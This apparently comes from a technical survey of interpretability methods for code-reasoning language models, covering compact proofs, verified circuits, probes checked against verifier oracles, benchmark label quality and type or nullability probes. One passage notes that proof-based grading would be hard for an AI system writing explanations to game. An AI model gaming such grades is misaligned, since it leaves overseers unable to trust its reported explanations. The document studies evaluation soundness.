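A low bound is harder to interpret, because it can result from a loose inequality as well as from a wrong explanation. The last two rows take about the same amount of computation and rest on largely the same explanation, but they differ in how they bound a sum such as f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimising the two terms separately is valid, but it lets y take different values in f and g, which can never happen. The better method first moves the average effect of y in g over to f, which loses less, though it relies on knowing which terms barely vary.

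There is some direct evidence that the bound measures faithfulness. Some proofs summarise the network's attention by a single direction. For one group of these proofs, Gross and colleagues found that across the 151 networks, bounds were tighter where that summary was more accurate (R² = 0.41).

In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (AXRP), Gross said that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and turned into a way to grade explanations. Such a grade is attractive partly because it would be hard for an AI system that writes explanations to game, since the proof is either valid or not.

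This method still needs some outside facts. The theorem is about how accurately the model names the largest number, so the proof needs a rule that determines which number is largest. That rule is an oracle for the task, and a claim about termination would need one too.

The main drawback is scale. Each additional number in the input multiplies the computation needed to try all inputs by at least 64, and going from 4 numbers to 20 multiplies the number of inputs by about 8 × 10²⁸. The computation needed for compact proofs grows more slowly, but small errors accumulate in them. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became worthless. Errors have more chances to combine in a deeper network.

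Gross told AXRP that he had not found a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, and he described projects that fine-tune networks to suppress the noise. But a proof about a fine-tuned network would not be a proof about the original.

### Proofs about circuits

Two papers from 2026 prove narrower claims, about circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) starts from the observation that a circuit may match the full network on sample inputs but stop matching when those inputs change slightly.

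The method joins the network and a copy of the candidate circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier then determines whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in a small region around the sample inputs. The algorithm removes components one at a time and keeps each removal only if the verifier certifies that the outputs stay within that tolerance.

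They compared this with the same algorithm using only sample inputs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the results were:

| Method | Matches across the whole region | Average circuit size | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample inputs only | 46.5% of circuits | 16.5 filters | 0.23 seconds |
| Verifier | 100% of circuits | 19.2 filters | 2,971 seconds |

On three other image collections, between 9.5% and 27.6% of the sample-based circuits matched across the region. The guarantee holds, but obtaining it took about 13,000 times as long on CIFAR-10, and the networks were small vision models that verifiers can handle.

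A proof that a circuit matches the network also does not show that it is the only circuit that does. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1, and this always equals x₂. The first component alone outputs x₂. The second outputs x₁ and the fourth outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, so combining these two by the same rule also gives x₂. Both circuits match the network perfectly, so a proof that one of them matches is not enough to show that it is the mechanism.

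Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, looked for small circuits in a language model the size of GPT-2 after removing its normalisation steps, which rescale activations and are hard to verify. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task was right on all 256 new prompts in each of the first two rounds of testing, but missed one of 512 in the third and last round. For a similar task with brackets, the circuit was exact only when it kept all 144 attention heads.

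Somani then replaced two attention heads with short programs that select positions by explicit rules. He froze everything else and adjusted only the weights that carry information through those heads. The final circuit has three connections, running from the input embedding through the first MLP and one of the programmed heads to the output.

For this circuit, the verifier proved that:

- it chooses the correct mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list;
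- irrelevant differences between those prompts do not change its choice;
- each connection is necessary for 640 of the prompts;
- changing every coordinate of the final activation by up to 0.01 never changes the choice.

The last result follows from a short calculation. Let m be the correct mark's lead in score over the other mark, and let u and v be the weights that turn the final activation into the two scores. Changing each coordinate of the activation by at most ε can reduce the lead by at most ε‖u − v‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The choice is therefore safe if ε is less than m/‖u − v‖₁. The smallest value of this limit on any prompt was about 0.015, and the full set of checks took 67 seconds.

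Somani states that these guarantees apply to the modified model and the listed prompts, not to the original model. The proof shows that the circuit can do the task by itself, but the full modified model was still correct on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with both programmed heads disabled. The model already had this backup route before Somani installed the programs.

A separate experiment in the paper shows that a solver can find errors that testing on examples misses. A proposed explanation of another quotation circuit agreed with that circuit on every example in the dataset, but the solver found an input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, where the circuit output a single mark and the explanation predicted a double one.

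### Comparing the probe with the oracle and the model's answer

None of these methods gives a complete, certified account of a large, ordinarily trained language model. But a researcher can easily ask the model whether the loop always ends, and compare the probe's output with both the model's answer and the oracle's. This comparison is the main reply to the critics, because it checks the probe against a fact about the model as well as a fact about the program.

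There are four possible outcomes for a yes-or-no property. The table uses the x − 2 loop, where the oracle's answer to "does it always end?" is no.

| Probe | Model's answer | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The probe reads the model's conclusion, works out the answer itself, or follows the same surface cue as the model |
| No | Yes | The probe works out the answer itself, or the model encodes the right answer but does not use it when it replies |
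| Yes | Yes | The probe reads the model's false belief, or the same cue misleads both |
| Yes | No | The probe is probably bad, since it is wrong about the program and about the model's answer |

The first outcome is usually the most common and the least informative. Cases where the model is wrong are more useful, because a probe cannot then match both the oracle and the model.

Suppose a model answers correctly for 800 of 1,000 programs, and two probes each agree with the oracle on 800. Probe A makes exactly the same mistakes as the model, while probe B makes its mistakes independently of the model's.

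| Outcome | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and model both right | 800 | 640 |
| Only the probe right | 0 | 160 |
| Probe and model both wrong | 200 | 40 |
| Only the model right | 0 | 160 |

Both probes are 80% accurate against the oracle on whether a loop ends, so that comparison alone can't distinguish them. But probe A matches the model's answer on all 1,000 programs and probe B on only 680, so probe A is much better evidence about what the model concluded.

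The meaning of the result depends on the probe's training labels. A probe trained on the model's own answers is expected to agree with them. It is more surprising when a probe trained on the oracle's labels repeats the model's errors on new programs, because its training rewarded correct answers. The researcher should also read the activation before the model begins to answer, or the probe may only detect the word "yes".

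The model and the probe may still agree because of a shared cue. If a variable is named `countdown`, for example, both might predict that the loop ends because of the name. An interchange intervention can help test for this by copying the value along the probe's direction from a "no" run into a "yes" run. If this changes the model's answer, and swaps between two "yes" runs do not, the answer depends on that direction and the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

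The case where only the probe is right is harder to resolve. One check is to train the same kind of probe on the input embeddings, before any layer has processed them. If that probe does equally well, the original probe is probably computing the answer from the tokens itself. If probes succeed only in later layers, the model may have computed the answer but failed to use it. However, later layers also combine information from different tokens, which makes it easier for a probe to compute the answer itself.

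The comparison also requires examples that the model gets wrong. Mueller and colleagues remove all such examples before they score methods for finding variables. That is reasonable when the aim is to explain how a model succeeds, but the model and the oracle agree on every remaining example, so those examples can't reveal a false belief. One experiment on code keeps the model's mistakes and separates whether a program is correct from whether the model's verdict on it is correct.

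A strong model may make too few errors on easy programs to distinguish a probe that reads the model from one that solves the problem itself. If the model is right about 99% of 1,000 loops, only the ten it gets wrong can separate the two probes. The researcher then needs harder programs that the verifier can still decide. These are easier to get for loops than for most concepts because the verifier can label as many new loops as the test requires.

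## Benchmarks whose labels come from a checker, and how far to trust them

To compare a probe with an oracle and with the model's own answers, a researcher needs many labelled programs, including some that the model gets wrong. Software researchers have built several suitable collections to score language models' answers or to test analysis tools. None of the papers that introduced these collections examines a model's activations, but an interpretability researcher can reuse the programs and labels if the labels are true and the model can judge the property at all.

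### One run or every run

Some labels describe a single run of a program. For *CodeSense*, Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran 744 real software projects on their tests or on automatically generated inputs, and recorded the values at each statement. They asked models how many times a loop repeats on a given input, which way a branch goes, or whether two pointers hold the same address at a given line. The labels are exact for the recorded run, but they don't show whether the two pointers could hold the same address in another run.

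*CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) traces 255 Python solutions to 60 programming problems and asks models for the final output and for intermediate values. It calls the questions about intermediate values "probes", but these are text prompts, not classifiers applied to the model's activations.

TraceEval, from Li, Jiang and colleagues' *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026), covers function calls. They had GPT-5.4 add a short driver to each of thousands of source files so that the file could run by itself, and recorded which function called which. In one program, a function makes different calls in its `if` and `else` branches, and the driver's input always leads to the `if` branch. A model that lists the `else` calls loses marks, which is fair if the question is which calls happen when this driver runs, but would be unfair if it were which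 calls the function can make.

*CoRe* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), whose name is almost the same as that of Gao's benchmark, uses the opposite convention. Its questions are about whether one variable or line of code depends on another. In one example, `x` is 0, and the program sets `y` to 0 if `x` equals 0 and to 1 otherwise. *CoRe* counts the second assignment as depending on `x`, although that assignment never runs. A probe that learned one convention would be less accurate on labels that follow the other, even if it read the model perfectly.

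Labels that make a claim about every run of a program are harder to obtain. Bayer and colleagues took theirs from SV-COMP, whose tasks come with expected verdicts. Labels for races are also available from DataRaceBench, a set of small programs that use OpenMP, a standard way to split work among threads. According to *DataRaceBench V1.4.1 and DataRaceBench-ML V0.1* (2023), DataRaceBench's maintainers sort each new program into "race" or "no race" and mark the two conflicting places in the code. They built the suite to evaluate race detection tools, and *Data Race Detection Using Large Language Models* (2023) applied it to language models. For types, *An Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Type and Call Graph* (2024) uses TypeEvalPy, a set of Python snippets with annotated types, and automatically generates thousands more cases.

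| Benchmark | Property | Languages | Size | Oracle | Tested so far by its creators or users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-COMP selection | Memory safety, overflow, termination, reachability, races | C | 500 tasks | The competition's expected verdicts | Bayer and colleagues: answers of 14 models |
| CoRe | Data and control dependency, information flow | C/C++, Java, Python | 12,553 questions on 180 functions | A simple static tool, corrected by people | Xie and colleagues: answers of 10 models |
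| CodeSense | Values, loop counts, branches, pointers | Python, C, Java | 4,483 questions | Execution traces | Roy and colleagues: answers of 14 models |
| CoRE | Outputs and intermediate values | Python | 1,978 samples from 255 programs | Execution traces | Gao and colleagues: answers of 8 models |
| TraceEval | Which function calls which | Python, JavaScript, Java | 10,583 programs | One traced run per program | Li and colleagues: answers of 10 models |
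| DataRaceBench | Data races | C/C++, Fortran | 116 programs in version 1.2, more since | Its authors' classification | Race detection tools, later language models |
| TypeEvalPy | Types | Python | 154 snippets with 860 types; 7,121 generated cases | Annotations supplied with the snippets | Answers of language models |

The benchmarks' sizes are not comparable. CoRe has about 70 questions per function, so a random split would put questions about the same function in both the training and test sets. Li and colleagues avoid this in TraceEval by assigning each source repository to only one of the two sets. CodeSense has only 49 questions about pointers.

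CoRe's labels also depend partly on human judgement. Xie and colleagues wanted to take the labels from existing static analysers, but most of these analyse a compiler's intermediate code, whose values often have no name in the source, and they found no practical tool that was accurate enough for Python. So they wrote a simple tool to draft the labels, then corrected them by hand, which took each annotator an average of 37 minutes per function.

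### How 14 models did on the SV-COMP tasks

Bayer and colleagues started from about 40,000 verification tasks and kept only those that fit in a single file. From these they chose 100 for each of five properties. A program is memory safe if it never reads, writes or frees memory improperly and never loses track of memory it still holds. Reachability means that some run can reach a designated error function.

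For each property, half the programs satisfy it and half violate it, and the same balance holds within each band of program length, up to 400 lines. The models ran with their optional "thinking" mode off but were prompted to go through the code step by step. Each model attempted every task four times. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the 14 models.

| Model | Property holds | Property violated |
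|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.3 | 92.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.9 | 90.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 95.8 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.4 | 56.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 97.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 97.5 | 38.7 |

The middle column means little by itself, because a model can score well there by answering "holds" too often. Mistral Large 3 ranks second of the 14 models in that column but detects only half of the violations. In one run of the whole experiment, the 14 models missed 1,069 violations and raised only 148 false alarms.

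The imbalance grows with program length. Qwen3-32B detected 90.0% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines but only 32.1% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Even Claude Opus 4.7 fell to 77.7% in that range. Accuracy on programs that have the property barely changed. This is likely because a longer program has more places where a violation could occur, while a model that answers "holds" by default is still right about programs that have the property.

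Claude attributed 44% of the missed violations to overlooking the input or path that triggers the bug, and 19% to faulty reasoning. In another 27%, the model found the bug but dismissed it. For example, when one program wrote 41 bytes into a 40-byte structure, Devstral 2, a Mistral model, calculated that the write was one byte too long but accepted it because the extra byte was still on the stack.

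Bayer and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the output of a symbolic execution tool. The best training set had only 3,208 traces, each from a program with a bug that the tool had proved to occur on every feasible input. With thinking mode on, the share of violations the model detected rose from 48.0% to 67.3%. Training on the same C files without the traces made the model worse than it was before training. Accuracy on programs that have the property fell, but mostly because more replies hit the length limit before reaching a verdict. The model also detected more termination violations, which the tool does not check for, with the share rising from 82.5% to 94.5%.

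This result could be useful for interpretability because it provides two versions of one model, with the same architecture but different ability. A method said to find a representation of termination could be run on both. The researchers have not released the trained weights, but training took about ten minutes on eight GPUs, so others could repeat it.

Scores like these become outdated quickly. The strongest current models are newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and probably do better. Most of them are also closed, which matters more here than their accuracy.

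### Choosing a model to study

Researchers outside the companies that train models can read activations only from models with public weights. The next table covers four such models from the SV-COMP study. Each number is the average of the model's accuracy on programs that have the property and its accuracy on programs that violate it, rounded to a whole percentage, so guessing would score 50.

| Model | Memory safety | Overflow | Termination | Reachability | Races |
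|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58 | 63 | 87 | 72 | 70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68 | 73 | 92 | 75 | 73 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 87 | 78 | 89 | 81 | 88 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94 | 92 | 88 | 89 | 94 |

Qwen3-8B is a reasonable model to study for termination but a poor one for memory safety. The gap is even larger on long programs. On programs of 101 to 400 lines, Qwen3-32B averages about 93% on termination and 53% on memory safety, though each figure is based on only about twenty programs.

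On those long programs, probing Qwen3-32B's activations for memory safety would be a poor test of the method, because the model hardly does better than guessing. A probe might fail because the activations don't contain the information, and one that reached 85% would probably be using cues in the text or doing part of the analysis itself. For termination, the model clearly has the information in some form, so a failed probe would count against the method.

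The models in this study wrote out an analysis before they gave a verdict. A model that needs 300 words of reasoning to decide whether a loop ends may not have reached a conclusion by the last token of the program, where a researcher would naturally put the probe. The model's accuracy when it must answer immediately is a fairer measure of what the activations can contain at that point.

A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the information being tested. On TraceEval, the strongest of the ten models, Claude Opus 4.6, had an average F1 of 72.9% for predicted calls, while Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B had 9.5%. After training on 8,454 further programs, Qwen reached 65.1%. Li and colleagues attribute much of the gain in small models to bookkeeping, such as writing the name of a called function in the expected form. The untrained model may therefore have tracked many calls that it reported in the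 wrong format.

The wording of the instructions also matters. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5 had to answer without written working. It predicted every output of every solution correctly for 84.6% of problems, but answered only 19.0% of the questions about intermediate values correctly. With written working, the second figure rose to 64.9%. Gao and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct outputs by superficial heuristics. That may be part of the explanation, but under the same instructions DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 56.0% on outputs and 68.0% on intermediate values. It would be odd for GPT-5 to be much better at predicting final results but so much worse at the steps, unless the two models also reacted differently to the instruction to answer directly.

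The form of the question also changes the score. On CoRe, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 91.7% when asked whether one element of a program depends on another. When asked to list everything that influences an element, it gave the complete list only 50.3% of the time. A researcher who wants to probe for a dependency between two named variables should therefore measure the model on that question.

Models can also get right answers by using surface patterns. Roy and colleagues found that models did better on pointers than on most other questions, and suspect that the models had connected assignments such as `p = q` with the definition in the prompt. The 14 models they tested are old and mostly small, and even the best, Claude 3.5, got fewer than 30% of single C statements right. But a stronger model could use the same pattern, and a probe for whether two pointers hold the same address could then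 succeed by detecting the assignment.

### Race verifiers on real programs

For the label "no data race", a sound verifier is the strongest oracle short of a checked proof. *Sound Static Data Race Verification for C* (Holter, Saan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such verifiers work outside competitions. The team includes developers of Goblint, which won SV-COMP's data race category in 2023 without a wrong answer.

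Seven verifiers ran on 18 real C programs, with a limit of two hours of processor time per run. The programs averaged 6,664 lines, compared with 180 in the competition's race category. Five of the tools returned no verdict on any program because they ran out of time or memory, crashed, or met an unsupported library function or piece of syntax. Of the other two, Goblint confirmed that 2 of the 18 programs were race free, and Locksmith confirmed one of the same programs. In the competition, the participating tools had together confirmed 678 of 705 race-free tasks.

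None of the seven found a definite race. ThreadSanitizer, which monitors a program while it runs, found races in at least seven of the 18.

Holter and colleagues then worked out which coding patterns had made the verifiers fail and wrote 20 small programs that isolate them. In one pattern, several threads share an array but each uses only its own slot, so there is no race. To prove this, a verifier has to show that every thread has a different index, which is hard when the number of threads has no fixed limit.

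For most patterns the researchers also wrote a version with a race, which applies the minimal-pair test to the oracle itself. A verifier that reports both versions as race free cannot analyze the pattern correctly, even though its answer on the race-free version is correct. Deagle, which had come second in the competition, made this mistake on six patterns, Goblint on two and Locksmith on one. Only 8 of the 20 patterns received correct and reliable results from at least one tool.

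These findings don't show that many SV-COMP labels are wrong. The expected verdicts come with the tasks, and the organisers score the tools against them. Bayer and colleagues write that formal verification tools established the ground truth, but that is too simple for the race labels, because in 2023 no tool could prove that 27 of the 705 race-free tasks were free of races. Holter and colleagues have since added their own small programs to the competition, after checking them by hand and with ThreadSanitizer. Those labels are probably right, since the programs are short and other experts reviewed them. But when no verifier can handle a program, its "race free" label depends on a human argument.

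### The programs that drop out

When a checker times out or returns "unknown", it is easiest to leave the program out of the benchmark. The benchmark can then mislead even if every remaining label is true, because it contains only programs the checker could decide.

Only two of the 18 programs in the experiment on real programs were verified. Both are race free, and at 521 and 817 lines they are among the four shortest. For racy examples, a researcher might add the programs in which ThreadSanitizer found a race. The paper's text counts seven of these, but its results table marks eight. Six of the eight have more than 2,000 lines, so a rule that calls any program under 1,000 lines race free would be right about both race-free programs and six of the eight racy ones without considering threads. Ten programs are too few to train a probe, but length could also predict the labels in a large collection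 if verifiers confirm mostly short programs and test runs find races mostly in long ones.

The effect can be large even when one tool supplies both labels. Imagine 1,000 programs with one loop each, and a verifier that handles simple counting loops much better than other loops:

| Kind of loop | Always ends | Does not always end | What the verifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counter | 450 | 50 | All 500 |
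| Anything else | 250 | 250 | 25 that always end and 150 that do not |

A probe might detect only simple counters, predicting "always ends" for them and "does not always end" for every other program. On all 1,000 programs, it is right about 450 + 250 = 700 times, or 70%. The verifier decides 675 of these programs, and on those the probe is right about 450 + 150 = 600 times, or 89%. Every label is correct, but the probe's accuracy is 19 points higher on the decided programs because the verifier does not decide most of the programs the probe gets wrong.

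Real collections lose far more than a third of their candidates. Bayer and colleagues ran symbolic execution on a million C files and obtained about 34,000 usable traces for their training data. TraceEval began with tens of thousands of source files. Most of the rejected files were dropped because GPT-5.4 could not replace their outside libraries with working stand-ins. The programs that remain therefore depend little on other software, or depend on it in simple ways.

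It is also a mistake to assume that code is type safe because a checker gives no warning. Mypy, a type checker for Python, skips the bodies of functions without type annotations by default, so it does not report type errors inside them.

A researcher can reduce the problem by reporting how many programs the checker left undecided and how they differ from the rest. Balancing the classes within each length band, as in the SV-COMP study, removes length as a cue but leaves others, such as the kind of loop. A researcher can also generate programs whose labels follow from their construction. In the family `while (x != 0) x = x - k;`, the label for every k follows from arithmetic, even for values where a checker might time out.

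### Answers hidden in the text

Bayer and colleagues removed all comments from their programs because a language model reads comments that a verifier ignores. The same precaution is needed for DataRaceBench, because its 2021 release added the correct answer to every program, as RSE-ops' *dataracebench 14.0* (2021) reports. Its file names also give the answer. For instance, the `no` in `DRB112-linear-orig-no.c` means that the program has no race. If the comment or the file name stays in the prompt, a probe can get every label right without detecting anything about threads.

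Removing comments leaves the names of functions and variables. Programmers who write a test case for a bug often name these after the bug, so a researcher should also rename identifiers consistently and check whether the probe's accuracy falls.

A model may also have memorised the answer from its training data. Bayer and colleagues did not test for this, but thought it unlikely that the verdicts appear in training data next to the programs. That seems optimistic, since SV-COMP publishes its tasks openly, each with a metadata file that lists the expected verdict. A model that has memorised a program's verdict might represent it without having analysed the code, and a probe would detect it just as easily. Testing on new programs, or on old ones with a small edit that reverses the label, would distinguish memorisation from analysis.

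### Passing tests and being correct

Many labels in code research mean only that a program passed its tests. For the x − 2 loop, a single test that starts `x` at 6 passes with 100% line coverage, but the loop runs forever whenever `x` starts at an odd number.

Adding tests makes an incorrect program less likely to pass, but the probability can fall slowly. A program that gives the wrong result on 5% of inputs passes n randomly chosen tests with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 66% for 8 tests and 29% for 24. Tests chosen to cover unusual cases catch more errors than random ones, but how many more depends on whether their author thought of the case that fails.

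Whether passing the same tests is enough to label programs equivalent depends on the claim. Gao and colleagues treat solutions to a problem as equivalent if they all pass its tests, which number about 24 on average. Their labels are sound because they ask models only about inputs from those tests, on which the solutions agree. It would be riskier to use the same solutions as semantics-preserving pairs for a probe about all runs, because two solutions might differ on an untested input. A probe that gave them different readings could then be right.

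Taking "fails" labels from tests and "holds" labels from proofs combines two different kinds of selection, as the example with program length showed. A researcher may want to do this because a single failing test proves a failure.

### When the specification is wrong or unusual

A verifier decides whether a program meets a formal specification, which may differ from what a reader expects. The overflow property in SV-COMP covers only signed integers, because C defines what happens when an unsigned integer wraps around. The x − 2 loop therefore satisfies "no overflow", although `x` jumps from 1 to 4,294,967,295.

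For memory safety, a task may assume that a request for memory never fails. A program that uses the memory without checking whether the request succeeded then counts as safe, though many C programmers would call that a bug. Whether a program counts as safe can also depend on integer size. Adding 1 to a signed `long` that holds 2,147,483,647 overflows on a system where `long` has 32 bits, but not where it has 64. In the SV-COMP selection, 397 programs assume a 32-bit system and 91 assume a 64-bit one.

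Bayer and colleagues state these assumptions in the prompt. A researcher who gives the model only the program would test it against rules it was not given and mistake some correct judgements for errors. The assumptions should also come before the code, so that the activations on the code can reflect them.

The competition keeps a list of tasks with incorrect specifications, and the study excluded them. In an earlier attempt, the same team began with about 1,000 test programs for CBMC, another C verifier, but only 179 had unambiguous labels. In some of the rest, the verdict depended on the compiler or the version of the C standard, and in others it depended on command-line options that the model never saw.

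### What label errors do to a probe's score

Suppose 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong, at random. A perfect probe then disagrees with the wrong labels and scores 95%. An imperfect probe loses a point wherever it is right and the label is wrong, but gains one where both are wrong. With a label error rate e, a probe of true accuracy a has measured accuracy

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

For e = 0.05 this gives m = 0.05 + 0.9a.

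| True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 80% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% |

Random errors pull every score towards 50% and shrink the difference between two probes by a tenth, but they don't change which probe scores higher, apart from chance variation. If both classes are equally common, the same formula converts a true AUROC into a measured one. A researcher who knows e can recover the true score from the measured one with a = (m − e)/(1 − 2e).

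With 100 programs per property, the SV-COMP selection is better suited to testing a probe than to training one. A linear probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers has more weights than the selection has programs, so it can usually fit any labels on those programs perfectly, including wrong ones.

The actual error rate is rarely known. In CoRe, two annotators agreed on 87.5% of labels, and a third person settled the rest. If the two err independently at the same rate p on yes-or-no labels, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so a disagreement rate of 12.5% implies that p is about 6.7%. If the third person is equally reliable, about 1.3% of the final labels are wrong. This rough estimate is probably too low, because both annotators started from the same tool's draft and may have overlooked the same mistakes.

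For SV-COMP, high model scores are weak evidence that the "holds" labels are right. Models tend to answer "holds" when they overlook a bug, and an unsound verifier confirms programs in which it has overlooked one. Claude Opus 4.7 could therefore agree with 98.3% of the "holds" labels even if 5% of them were wrong, because it could miss the same bugs as the verifier.

Errors that follow a pattern in the text do more damage than random ones. Imagine 1,000 programs labelled by a verifier with the flaw that Deagle showed. In 100 of them, each thread receives its own data structure. Half of those 100 have a race, but the verifier labels all 100 race free, and its other 900 labels are correct. The overall error rate is again 5%. Compare two probes:

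| Probe | Agrees with the labels | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks races perfectly | 950 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Tracks races, but answers "race free" whenever it detects the separate structures | 1,000 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |

The test ranks the worse probe first. Training on these labels would also favour the shortcut, since learning it removes the last 5% of apparent errors. Adding more programs labelled by the same verifier would not help, because their labels would contain the same mistake.

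A score that is too good can reveal the problem. If a hand check of a random sample suggests that about 5% of the labels are wrong, and a probe still matches 99% of the labels on new programs, the probe must be reproducing most of the errors, so something in the programs predicts them. A more direct check is to add a race to some of the race-free programs and rerun the verifier. If its verdict does not change, neither its labels nor a probe trained on them can be trusted for programs with that pattern.

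## Types and nullability

A type checker can determine what kind of value a variable holds and whether it may be null. Researchers have looked for both properties in language models' activations. Some of their experiments show only that a probe can decode the property. Others test whether the probe relies on shortcuts, whether changing activations along a direction changes the output, or whether the model ordinarily uses what the researchers found.

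### Values that may be missing

Sanchez-Stern and Tondwalkar of dmodel studied nullability using Pythia, a family of open language models in many sizes, with copies (checkpoints) saved throughout training. In their benchmark, NullabilityEval, the models continue 15 unfinished Python programs in which a value that may be `None` flows from one place to another. The score is coarse because each program is worth almost seven percentage points.

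Working out whether a variable may be `None` can take more than one step. To tell that `item` may be `None` in `for item in [4, None, 7]:`, a model has to infer the list's type from its contents and then use that to infer the type of `item`.

To look inside the models, the researchers used the type checker mypy to label each read of a variable as nullable or not, and trained mass-mean probes on the activations. A mass-mean probe uses only two averages. Its direction is

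θ = (average h over nullable reads) − (average h over the other reads),

and its score for a new activation h is θ·h. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1). Then θ is (2, 0), the averages themselves score 6 and 2, and a natural threshold is 4. An activation of (2.5, 9) scores 5, so the probe reports "nullable". The second coordinate has no effect because the averages agree on it.

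An ordinary linear probe adjusts every weight to separate the classes, so it can fit accidental differences between the training programs. A mass-mean probe is less able to do this, but it still picks up any cue that differs on average between the classes. If nullable reads often come soon after a call to `.get`, θ will partly point towards `.get`.

The finding that Pythia develops a concept of nullability with size and training is more convincing for training than for size. Larger models have more numbers per token, so a probe could do better on them even if they represent nullability no better. Two checkpoints of the same model have equally long activations and can process the same labeled programs, so if the probe does better on the later one, the model must have changed in some relevant way. The change could still be something simpler than nullability, such as a better record of nearby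 words.

These probes support the first of the four claims, that a probe can decode the property from the activations. To support the second claim, they would have to be correct on minimal pairs, such as two programs that differ only in whether a check for `None` comes before the read.

### A lenient checker and a strict one

Besides skipping the bodies of functions without type annotations, mypy by default treats the results of such functions as compatible with everything. Consider this code, where `table` is a dictionary of integers:

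```python
def find(key):
    return table.get(key)

def next_size(key: str) -> int:
    size = find(key)
    return size + 1
```

If `table` has no entry for `key`, `find` returns `None` and the addition crashes. Mypy reports no error, because `find` has no annotations. A stricter checker could infer from the body of `find` that `size` may be `None` and reject the program. Sanchez-Stern and Tondwalkar define a standard stricter than mypy, which they call mypy++.

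Whether a model seems to understand nullability depends on how strict the checker is. dmodel found that models satisfy many of the type checker's requirements within a local scope before they start to track nullability across the program. A model at that stage may pass mypy's checks, since mypy often requires nothing more when functions lack annotations. Under a stricter checker, the same model fails whenever its code ignores the possibility that an unannotated function returns None. A claim that models understand nullability above a certain size is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the checker.

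The choice also affects probes. When `next_size` reads `size`, a probe that reports "may be `None`" is correct, but it would be marked wrong if the labels came from mypy and counted only variables that mypy types as nullable. Training on those labels would teach the probe to ignore `None` values that pass through unannotated code.

A stricter checker isn't always more accurate. If the rest of the program only calls `next_size` with keys that are in the table, `size` is never `None`, and a checker that can't establish this will raise a false alarm.

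### Types that nobody wrote down

In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) tested how much type information models encode when the code doesn't state it. They generated the same programs in Java, which requires type declarations, in Python with annotations, and in Python without them, with 90,000 examples of each. They randomized names and constants separately for each version so that a Java program and its Python counterpart would not share them.

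Each program contains a call with part of the function's name missing. In one Python example, `f_a(x)` returns `x + 1`, `f_b(xs)` returns `len(xs)`, and the program sets `n = 30328` before the incomplete call on `n`. Only `f_a` works, because `n` is an integer, which has no length. In every program, the two functions take different types, so the argument's type determines the answer.

The models were CodeLlama, with 7 billion parameters, and SantaCoder, with 1.1 billion. Both can fill a gap in the middle of a text. The prompt contains the code before the gap, the code after it, and then a marker, after which the model writes the missing part. Gorgone and Carcassi read the activations at that marker, where the model has already processed the whole program. They trained linear probes to predict the type of the argument, the type of the call's result, and which of the two functions belongs in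 the gap. The eight possible types were strings, Booleans, integers, floating-point numbers, and lists of each.

They report selectivity, but their control differs from Hewitt and Liang's in that the random labels vary from one occurrence of a word to the next. No probe can learn to predict such labels on new programs, so accuracy on the control stays near chance. The selectivity scores are therefore roughly accuracy above chance, and they don't show whether a probe is partly computing the answer itself.

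The table gives selectivity in percentage points for probes trained and tested on the same kind of code, with CodeLlama first and SantaCoder second.

| Code | Argument type (maximum 87.5) | Result type (maximum 87.5) | Function (maximum 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 87, 87 | 91, 83 | 50, 47 |
| Python with annotations | 86, 86 | 83, 79 | 47, 43 |
| Python without annotations | 84, 85 | 44, 40 | 12, 4 |

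The maximums assume that the control performs exactly at chance. Only one score, 91, exceeds its maximum, so the control for that probe was right at most 9% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

In unannotated Python, the probes identify the argument's type about 97% of the time. But they pick the right function only about 62% of the time for CodeLlama and 54% for SantaCoder, where chance is 50%. The low accuracy on functions is surprising at first, because the argument's type determines the function.

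The two tasks need different amounts of inference, however. In the example, the digits in `n = 30328` show that `n` is an integer, so the model only has to connect the call to that line. To choose the function, it also has to work out what each function accepts. The function's first line states this in Java and annotated Python, but in unannotated Python the model has to infer it from the body, for instance from a call to `len`, which needs an argument with a length.

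The result-type scores fit this explanation. In unannotated Python, they correspond to an accuracy of about 57% for CodeLlama and 53% for SantaCoder. A probe that recovered the return types of both functions, but not which function the program calls, would be right at least half the time. So these scores are weak evidence that the models infer the type of the call's result.

When Gorgone and Carcassi trained CodeLlama's function probe on unannotated Python, it scored 12 on that kind of code but 29 on both annotated Python and Java. The probe had evidently found a direction related to the choice of function, which suggests that the problem lies in the model's activations and not in the probe. The activations seem to carry information about that choice less reliably when the code has no annotations. Comparing the probe's answers with the functions CodeLlama chose would be a good way to check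 this.

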